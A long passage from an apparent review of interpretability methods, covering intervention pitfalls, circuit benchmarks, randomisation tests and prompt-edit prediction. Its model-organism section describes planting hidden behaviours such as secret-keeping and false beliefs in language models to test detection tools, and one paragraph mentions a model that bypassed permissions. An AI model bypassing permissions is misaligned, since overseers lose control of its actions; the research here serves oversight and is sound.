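The images in each pair differed in both count and answer, so the interventions do not show what the middle-layer patches represented. The patches probably did not carry the complete count. In one example, Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into an image that contained only the rectangle. The answer rose to two, but never to three. They found the same general pattern across the 20 pairs they tested.

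Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch when six language models counted identical items. A linear readout at the final token could recover the count at every layer they tested. It was most precise in the early layers, where its rounded estimate was correct 69 to 96 per cent of the time. But shifting the activation at this token along the fitted count direction almost never changed the models' answers.

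Copying the entire final-layer activation from another prompt transferred the first token of that prompt's answer. This still worked when the researchers restored the count direction to its original value, but copying the count direction alone never worked. The answer therefore depended on other parts of the activation.

Three of the six models used information about the count at earlier positions in the text. Their answers moved when Dai and Fan shifted the count direction at all the counted items from the middle layers onwards, but rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the internal count. The failed intervention at the final token therefore showed only that this direction had little effect at that token.

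The researchers also replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from a donor sequence of a different length, then had the model continue counting through new items. If the copied activations carried the running total, the new answer should be the donor's count plus the number of items that followed. One model gave exactly this answer in 10 of 13 cases, a second in 9 of 20 and a third in 7 of 18. Copying from a sequence with the same count changed nothing. Because the answer had to include items that came after the edit, the intervention could not have succeeded just by copying the donor's answer.

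In one model, replacing internal states from a story about moving objects with those from a matched story shifted some answers towards the second story's locations. The model still correctly reported the move that differed between the two stories in all 48 cases, so the swap had changed its information about the objects' locations without changing its reading of the text. When the model could reason in writing before answering, it reread the story and recovered the original state in 38 of 39 cases.

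### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also create an effect that the component never had in the original runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* It can arise when an intervention replaces only one direction in an activation, as interventions in distributed alignment search often do.

An activation might consist of two numbers, with values (0, 0) in the base run and (2, 0) in the source run. No later layer uses the first number. Raising the second would change the answer, but it is 0 in both runs. Copying either number, or both, from the source run into the base run therefore has no effect on the answer.

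Now suppose the search chooses the diagonal direction, which gives both numbers equal weight. The source activation's component along this diagonal is (1, 1), so putting it into the base activation changes the base from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second number is now 1, so the answer can change, even though that number was 0 in both original runs.

In general, let *d* be a direction that differs between the runs but is disconnected from the output. Let *w* be a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has the same value in both runs. If the two have length 1 and are at right angles, the misleading direction is

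*v* = (*d* + *w*) / √2.

If the activations differ by δ along *d*, their difference along *v* is δ/√2. Copying along *v* therefore adds

(δ/√2)*v* = (δ/2)*d* + (δ/2)*w*

to the base activation. The disconnected direction supplies the difference between the runs, and the dormant direction changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model that had to identify which of two people receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the recipient is Juana. Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, but the direction was in a layer that earlier work had found contributed very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in layers between two components that exchange the relevant information.

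Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to that study's methods for training and evaluating interventions.

The reply makes it uncertain how common the problem is, but the two-number example still shows that it can occur. Makelov and colleagues do not reject interventions on single directions. Elsewhere in the same model, they found a direction that appeared to carry the names' positions, and they confirmed its role with other experiments. An intervention on one direction is suspect if it works even though copying the whole component does nothing. But as the two mixed neurons showed, this can also happen with a genuine variable when the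 source has the same answer, so the comparison needs a source for which copying the whole component should change the output.

### Maps that fit any network

Distributed alignment search rotates activations, but the same idea works with any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, a perfect match says almost nothing about the network. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions, some map makes all the interventions agree. The conditions are:

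- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are
- different inputs always produce different activations
- every layer has activations that can lead to each possible output
- the network's layers have enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order
- the network solves the task.

The cup game shows roughly why this is possible. If every game produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the game from its activation and assign it the ball's correct location halfway through, even if the network never calculated that location. After an intervention, the map can return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then doing the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network, just as a powerful probe can calculate the ball's location from a list of swaps.

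Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice. For the task of identifying who receives an object, they used an algorithm that stored the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. It exceeded 80 per cent on a small random network for comparing pairs of objects. A good match therefore does not require the fifth condition.

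Restricting the map to rotations helps only if the network stores the relevant variables in a form that rotations can separate. Otherwise, a rotation may miss a variable the network uses, and a flexible map may find one that plays no role in the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. In one language model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

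In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever such a map exists. But they distinguish this from the algorithm explaining the network's behaviour. They hold that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property that the system uses, a condition much like Yetman's, and can also misrepresent the property.

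Suppose an internal state normally records whether two faces have the same expression. If it takes the value for "same" when one face is smiling and the other is frowning, and this leads to a wrong answer, the state has misrepresented the faces. To call this an error, a researcher needs a reason to prefer the simple algorithm for comparing faces over a more complicated one that includes the mistake and fits the network perfectly.

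The simple algorithm is preferable partly because it may let us predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by judging whether each pair matches, the child should also be able to compare the directions of arrows. We could not make such a prediction from a map that only connects each familiar input to the right internal value.

Sutter and colleagues' own experiments show why this requirement matters. A flexible map had low accuracy on sentences with names absent from its training data. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited examples or that the learned map will work on others. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore do not think rotations are always the right choice. The best restriction may depend on the network and the task, and they suggest judging it by whether the resulting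 explanation predicts behaviour researchers have not yet observed.

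## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

A probe or an intervention can suggest that a network tracks a ball, but researchers usually have no independent way to check. They therefore test their methods on networks whose workings they already know.

Many of these tests concern *circuits*. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation in a network. Suppose a network plays the cup game with ten of its connections, and a method reports eight connections, of which six are right. The two wrong ones are false positives, and the four it missed are false negatives. Two scores summarise the result:

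- precision = the share of reported connections that are right, here 6/8 or 75 per cent
- recall = the share of the circuit's connections that the method reports, here 6/10 or 60 per cent

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. A method that reports every connection in the network has perfect recall. Precision also depends on how rare the right connections are. If 100 of a network's 10,000 connections belong to the circuit, a method that finds all 100 but wrongly includes 1 per cent of the rest will report 199 connections, and almost half of them will be wrong.

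The same terms apply to simpler claims, such as "this network encodes where the ball is". Which errors a test can reveal depends on what the researcher knows about the network:

| Test network | What the researcher knows | Errors the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled from a program, or trained to follow one | The circuit | False positives and false negatives |
| Trained to have a planted behaviour | One thing the network learned | Mainly false negatives |
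| Untrained | That it has learned nothing | False positives |
| Ordinary, with measured behaviour | How its answers change when the prompt changes | Both, but only for claims about behaviour |

### Networks compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. The other selects certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

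One of their examples computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the first operation marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages these marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the operations and how they depend on one another.
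2. List the values that each operation could output.
3. Translate each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention head.
4. Assign these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the activation, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weights.

In the compiled network, the activation at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one marks whether the letter is "x", and one holds the running share. Anyone testing a probe or an intervention on this network can check the result against the exact location of each variable.

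But keeping variables separate also makes the test too easy. Copying single neurons would succeed on a Tracr network, where variables never mix, even though it failed on the two neurons that stored a mixture of the halfway place and the last swap. Lindner and colleagues can squeeze the variables into fewer dimensions so that they overlap, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that components consisting entirely of zeros remain. Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, unlike in networks that learn from examples, so a method could find the circuit just by looking for the parts that are not zero.

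### Networks trained to follow a program

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to follow a known circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The remaining one follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed for working out which of two people receives an object.

The training uses the interchange intervention as an objective instead of a test. The researchers first decide which component of the network should correspond to each part of the program. During training, they make the same intervention in the network and the program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ.

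This procedure, called interchange intervention training, never intervenes on the components that correspond to nothing in the program, so they can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which should affect the answer. Suppose the first component holds 3*x* + 2, the second holds *x*, the third holds −*x*, and the network outputs their sum. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 4.

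| Copied from the source | Sum of the three components | Output if only the first component mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| First component | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| Second component | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |

The network passes every intervention on the first component, although its output also depends on the other two. *Strict* interchange training therefore copies the unassigned components as well, and penalises the network if this changes its answer. The total penalty is

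loss = error without interventions + error after copying assigned components + *w* × error after copying unassigned components,

where *w* was between 0.4 and 10 for the 16 main models. The researchers trained these models until both kinds of intervention gave the right output every time on held-out inputs. In networks trained without the strict term, components outside the circuit often still changed the answer.

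Even strict training establishes the circuit only for certain interventions. Replacing components with their average activations changed the output only when the components were in the circuit, but replacing them with zeros also had an effect outside the circuit. This is likely because the strict training term allows a component outside the circuit to add the same amount to the output for every input. Copying the component's activation from another input keeps that amount, while setting it to zero removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be fully faithful to the networks, but note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

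They used the 16 main models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two.

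That ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, and the gradients in the InterpBench models were very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training the models to perfect agreement caused this. They also call the benchmark a worst-case test and argue that a method that fails on it will not work on the most advanced language models. This would follow only if the InterpBench models were easier to analyse in every respect, and the small gradients suggest that they are not. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence that a method will work on language models, because each InterpBench model is tiny and runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model runs many in the same components.

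### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Precision and recall require a known circuit, which ordinary language models do not have. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables, therefore trained one model to follow a known circuit. They scored methods on it by AUROC, here the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. For the other models they used *faithfulness*, which measures how much of the network's behaviour survives when the researcher replaces the activity outside the circuit:

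faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* measures how strongly the output favours one answer over another, and "empty" is the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit favours the first answer as strongly as the whole network does.

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still miss half of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Replacing either component alone with 0 never changes the output, so the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B are both perfectly faithful. If the known circuit is A and B together, each of these smaller circuits has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent.

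Intervening on a single component can reveal that a circuit is incomplete, but choosing the smallest faithful circuit cannot, because A and B are interchangeable. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that faithfulness can also rank two circuits of the same size in the wrong order. They started from circuits for 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four from published studies of ordinary language models, and made alternatives by swapping some components for others. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the full network's. On another 100 prompts, they measured its behaviour, usually by how often it gave the same answer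 as the full network. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the second measure.

Every task had misranked pairs, at rates of 0.7 to 16.3 per cent when signals from other prompts replaced the activity outside the circuit. The rate could depend very much on the replacement. When the task was to complete a range of years with a later year, the rate was 4.4 per cent with signals from other prompts and 53.4 per cent with zeros. Circuits that four automatic methods had found in the ordinary language models also had misranked pairs, at rates of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent with signals from other prompts.

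Many of the errors were small. For the edited circuits in ordinary language models, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was one percentage point when the replacement signals came from other prompts, or about three of the 300 test runs per circuit. When the replacements were zeros, it was 14 points, which is much harder to dismiss. The study judges which circuit is better by its behaviour under the same kind of replacement, not by its closeness to the known mechanism. The misranking rates therefore do not directly count mistakes about mechanisms, although the two measures probably agree in InterpBench, where the known circuits matched the full network's answers at least 97 per cent of the time.

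Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacement of signals from outside the circuit. The components inside the circuit receive these signals, so replacing them makes the components operate under conditions that would not occur in the intact network. A worse circuit may be less disrupted by these conditions. To test this, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked by faithfulness on both sets of prompts and restored some of the outside signals to their original values. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, and in 96 pairs at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets.

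Some of these corrections are unsurprising, because restoring most of the signals makes the test much more like running the whole network. The result is stronger for the 60 pairs where restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough, often just the signals into a single component.

### Planted behaviours and the traces they leave

A researcher can also plant one known behaviour in a network, without building a whole circuit, and check whether a method finds it. Researchers first used such known answers to test input-attribution methods, which score how much each word or pixel contributed to an output. Bastings and colleagues put artificial words in a text classifier's training data to give away the label, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those words as most important. Adebayo and colleagues had already tried the opposite in 2018, by randomising a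 trained network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the pictures meant to highlight important pixels could still look plausible afterwards.

In newer tests, researchers plant behaviours in language models, usually by further training an already trained model on a narrow set of texts. They call the result a model organism. One such model gives false advice about baking cakes, and another gives hints about a word it must keep secret. An interpretability tool passes if it helps an investigator discover the behaviour.

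Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that many of these tests are too easy. They examined 33 narrowly finetuned models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each one, they recorded activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after finetuning, and averaged the difference. They translated this difference into related words and added it to the model's activations while it generated text. With the difference added, a model finetuned to have false beliefs about cakes gave baking instructions when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

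They gave this information to an investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the models. It identified the general subject of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An investigator without the activation differences did so in only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. A result like this could make a tool look very good at finding hidden behaviour, even though the tool only needs to detect that every training text was about the same subject.

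The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. Removing it made the models worse at predicting their narrow training texts and made two of the three models tested better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated texts into the training also weakened the trace. When the training contained equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Success on a narrowly trained model is therefore weak evidence that a tool would find a behaviour that arose during ordinary training.

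How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how readable it is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three behaviours in two small language models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted most of the resulting models to show each behaviour about equally often. This control matters because a behaviour that appears more often is easier to discover by any method.

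Even so, tools that read activations found the behaviour much more easily in some versions of the model than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into one of the model's original training stages, as might happen with a behaviour that arises naturally, and usually harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. No training method consistently made the behaviour easiest to find across behaviours, models and tools, so a single success rate may depend more on the test model than on the tool.

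Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about one billion parameters, and even in their more realistic training, they deliberately taught the model one simple behaviour. Their results show that existing tests can be too easy, but not how readable an unplanned behaviour would be in a large model.

### Untrained networks and a dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the recordings with the usual method. The results appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a thousand independent tests produce about 50 false positives on average when there is no real effect.

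An untrained network is the equivalent of the salmon, because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of such networks. Probes can read properties of a text from them. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, find features in them that seem meaningful to people. Causal methods can also fail this way. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect interchange scores on random language models.

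The paper proposes to run the whole analysis again on many randomised versions of the network. Let *T* be the score of the explanation for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let *B* be the number of randomised versions. Then

*p* = (1 + the number of randomised versions that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If three of 100 randomised versions do at least as well as the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04, because both counts include the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 networks (itself and *B* randomised versions), so *p* would be 0.05 or lower at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any *B*, but with fewer than 19 randomised versions *p* is always above 0.05.

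The test gave very different results for three kinds of probe:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT were much more accurate than guessing. None was significantly more accurate than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised versions.
- For the latitude and longitude of named places, the researchers kept the word embeddings of the model Pythia-160M and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

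BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the first result. The probes used the average of the activations at all the tokens in a review, and this average keeps much of the information in the word counts even when BERT's weights are random.

The randomisation has to suit the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether the result depends on training at all, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which is useful for claims about individual neurons but cannot test an ordinary linear probe. A probe with its weights rotated to match would get exactly the same score, so *p* would always be 1.

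Beating the randomised versions shows that training made a difference, but not what the network learned. A probe could pass this test even on a network that had learned only the shortcut in the single-swap cup games. The test is still one of the easiest to apply to a large model, because it needs no known circuit and can reuse the model's own architecture.

The paper also recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They would also report how much the result varies with the data and the random seed. If several explanations fit equally well, as with components A and B, they would report all of them.

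### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

None of these tests uses ordinary models' everyday behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test that behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*, using a procedure called CHIVE. They cannot know what happens inside such a model, but they can edit a prompt and measure whether the answer changes.

In one example, a user asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*. Gemma said that *randomNum(10, 2)* gives numbers from 2 to 9, but it gives numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, so the misleading names were largely responsible.

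CHIVE finds and tests such cases automatically:

1. Collect 30 responses from the model to each prompt, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a second language model look for unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. Have an investigator edit the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collecting 30 new responses each time. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response.
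4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and keep only the well-supported investigations.

The researchers use claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They do not treat the investigator's explanation as the right answer because it may be wrong. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 responses to each version, the standard error of a change is at most about 13 points, so leaving out changes between 15 and 50 points avoids many labels that chance could have reversed.

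They also removed claims if the stated cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect did not reappear when a model repeated the edit. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing. The false claims are not obviously false, because each concerns an edit that the investigator chose to test.

The main experiment tested whether tools that read activations help predict these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could use one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which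 lists the features active in it. The table shows AUROC for Opus and two other predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It was also the same when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more tool calls or had another model improve the instructions overnight.

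The tools did influence the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder often led Opus to predict that an edit would have no effect. This raised Opus's accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect, but lowered it from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that did. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user had not named, and it filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

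These descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. The same kinds of tool do better on planted behaviours, where an investigator can often look for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the hard part is working out which of the prompt's many features matters.

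The result does not show that activations lack the information. Better tools might extract it, and some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The study also excluded interventions on the activations because these could come close to running the experiment, so its result is not evidence against interchange interventions.

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to predict how edits would affect their own answers. The models improved, including on a kind of prompt absent from their training. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the improvement need not have come from special access to their own internal states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since applied the procedure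 to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and obtained 4,520 training questions from 584 prompts.

CHIVE avoids the artificial training of the other test networks, but its known answers are about which parts of a prompt matter, not which internal state carries their effect. For example, renaming the parameters shows that the names misled Gemma, but not how. The behaviours are also fairly simple, and they all have causes that researchers can test by editing the prompt.

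Developers often use activation-reading tools where no such edit is available. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a claim from one of Anthropic's published model evaluations that a model that bypassed permissions regarded doing so as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them, and reporting separately what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

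## What a passed test says about inputs that were not tested

An intervention shows what a network does in one case. Predicting what the network would do in other cases requires an explanation of it, and several explanations may have passed the same tests. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) calls two models observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations, and interventionally equivalent if they also predict the same results under every intervention. Two models can be observationally equivalent and still predict different results for some interventions.

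### A shape reader and a colour reader

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, using images of three handwritten digits. In the simpler of their two versions, each digit is red or green and counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer. A small pointer selects the second digit (the "left" one), and a large pointer selects the third (the "right" one). The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small.

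Suppose an image shows 7, 2 and 9. The 7 is large, so it selects the 9, which is also large, so the label is 1. In all the images the researcher has observed, large digits are red and small ones are green. A network could therefore classify each digit by its shape or by its colour and give the same label either way. If the researcher recolours the 9 green, a network that uses shape still outputs 1, but one that uses colour outputs 0.

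Shape and colour are not the only possibilities. The network might call a digit large only if it has a large shape and red ink, or if it has either:

| What the network goes by | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | small | small | large | large |
| Colour | small | large | small | large |
| Both | small | small | small | large |
| Either | small | large | large | large |

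The observed images contain only the cases in the first and last columns, where all four rules agree. Each of the two middle columns has two possible answers, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules. The network may use a different rule for each of the three digits, so there are six unobserved cases and 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 candidate explanations. In general, *m* unobserved yes-or-no cases leave 2<sup>*m*</sup> candidates. A larger version of the task, with two pointers and four other digits, has 12 unobserved cases and 4,096 candidates.

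### The observational floor

Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Let *P* and *P*′ be two candidates that fit all the observed data, and let *R*(*P*, *P*′) be the share of allowed edits on which they predict different outputs. A learner studies the data and chooses an explanation *P̂*. The theorem says that for at least one candidate that fits the data, if that candidate is the truth, the learner's expected error on the edits is at least

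½ × the largest value of *R*(*P*, *P*′).

The proof is short. The learner receives the same data whether *P* or *P*′ is true, so it makes the same choice, or chooses at random with the same probabilities. Wherever *P* and *P*′ predict different outputs, *P̂* must disagree with at least one of them. Therefore

*R*(*P̂*, *P*) + *R*(*P̂*, *P*′) ≥ *R*(*P*, *P*′).

If two expected errors add up to at least *R*(*P*, *P*′), one of them must be at least half of *R*(*P*, *P*′). Sion's bound for a matched pair uses the same idea, that a predictor given identical inputs in two cases cannot be right in both if the correct answers differ.

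The researcher can make six single changes to the image of 7, 2 and 9, by recolouring any of the three digits or replacing it with a digit of the other size in the same colour. The shape and colour explanations make different predictions for all four edits to the 7 and the 9. They make the same prediction for each of the two edits to the 2, because the pointer does not select it. The floor for this image is therefore half of 4/6, or one third.

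If the left digit were also large, misreading the pointer would make no difference, and the explanations would differ on only two edits, so the floor would be one sixth. The two kinds of image are about equally common, so the average floor is one quarter, which matches the figure Khanzadeh and colleagues report for single changes. When they allowed up to two changes, the floor rose to 36 per cent.

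The theorem depends on which cases the data contain, not on the number of observed images. A larger sample can help by turning up rare cases, but not cases that never occur.

Khanzadeh and colleagues showed the difference with ordinary image networks. In this version of the task, colour varied continuously from green to red, and the training labels followed the digits' shapes. Colour always matched size in some training sets, while in others a small share of digits had a random colour. The table shows how often the networks' predictions differed from the shape-based label after an edit to a single digit.

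| Training images | Colour always matches | 1% of digits random | 10% of digits random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

The networks trained on 60,000 images in which colour always matched shape made no errors on held-out images of the same kind, but they disagreed with the shape labels on about 26 per cent of edits, almost exactly as often as a rule that uses only colour. The networks that had seen some random colours did much better on the edits but slightly worse on the held-out images, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. Someone who chose the network with the best held-out score would have chosen one that relied on colour.

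### Editing until the candidates agree

Since observation cannot separate the candidates, Khanzadeh and colleagues intervene. Their algorithm, interventional separation selection, works as follows:

1. List every candidate that fits the observed data.
2. Choose a cost limit for edits. In the red and green version, each change to a digit's size or colour costs 1.
3. Find an edit within the limit for which at least two remaining candidates predict different outputs. By default, the algorithm picks the cheapest.
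4. Make the edit, run the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no edit within the limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

Suppose that the network goes by shape and the starting image again shows 7, 2 and 9. The first four edits could be:

| Edit to the original image | Network's output | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 64 |
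| Recolour the 9 green | 1 | 32 |
| Replace the 9 with a small red digit | 0 | 16 |
| Recolour the 7 green | 1 | 8 |
| Replace the 7 with a small red digit | 0 | 4 |

The four remaining candidates differ only over how the network classifies the left digit. If each edit can make only one change, the algorithm stops here, because no single change can both select the left digit and alter it. If each edit can make two changes, the researcher can replace the pointer with a small red digit, which this network is now known to classify as small, and also recolour the left digit, a 2, red. A second edit replaces the pointer in the same way and swaps the 2 for a large green digit. Together, these two edits leave one candidate.

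For a network that relies on colour, the researcher would instead recolour the pointer to reach the left digit. The best edit depends on the results of the earlier ones. With a cost limit of 2, the algorithm never needed more than six image edits in the experiments. Six is also the smallest number that can guarantee a single answer from 64, since each edit has only two possible outcomes.

If the network's true mechanism was among the starting candidates, then when the algorithm stops, every remaining candidate gives the same output as the network for every allowed edit of this image within the cost limit. The true candidate always predicts the right output, so the algorithm never discards it. At the end, all the remaining candidates agree with one another on these edits, and therefore with the true one.

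The guarantee does not depend on probability or on how the researcher chose the edits, although a poor choice makes the process less efficient. The researcher can check the stopping condition without knowing which candidate is true. But the algorithm may leave several candidates, as it did after the fourth edit, without identifying the right one. These may differ on edits that exceed the limit, or on kinds of edit the researcher did not allow.

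### Auditing networks with coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues then used the algorithm to audit 18 networks on the version with continuous colours. They had built the networks so that a separate section processed each digit and output a single number, the network's estimate of how large the digit was. The audit had to determine how this number depended on shape and colour. Because colour was continuous, there were infinitely many possible answers, and the certificate allowed a difference of up to 0.05 in the output probability.

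An edit's size was the total change in colour, measured from 0 (green) to 1 (red), plus 1 for each digit replaced. With a limit of 0.5, the algorithm needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to issue a certificate, which covered about 212 allowed edits. These averages are for the 15 networks that the candidates could describe. The sizes of the edits added up to 4.0, compared with 33.9 when the researchers picked allowed edits at random and applied the same stopping test.

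A limit of 0.5 allows only recolouring, because replacing a digit counts as 1 towards the limit. A certificate at this limit therefore does not cover changes to a digit's shape. Raising the limit to 1 allowed replacements and increased the average to 37.6 edits, covering about 757.

The researchers checked every certificate by running all the edits it covered. For 96 per cent of the images, the candidates included the true mechanism, and no certificate was wrong in 1,728 runs on these images. For the other images, the set of candidates was too narrow, and 12 per cent of the certificates were wrong. The researchers had used a log of other digits to estimate how the network would read each digit, and some unusual digits fell outside the estimated range.

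### When the true mechanism is missing

An incomplete list of candidates can produce a false certificate without any warning. To show this, Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks that bypassed one particular unit. In every candidate, the network used that unit to read the pointer, but these networks read the pointer through a separate route.

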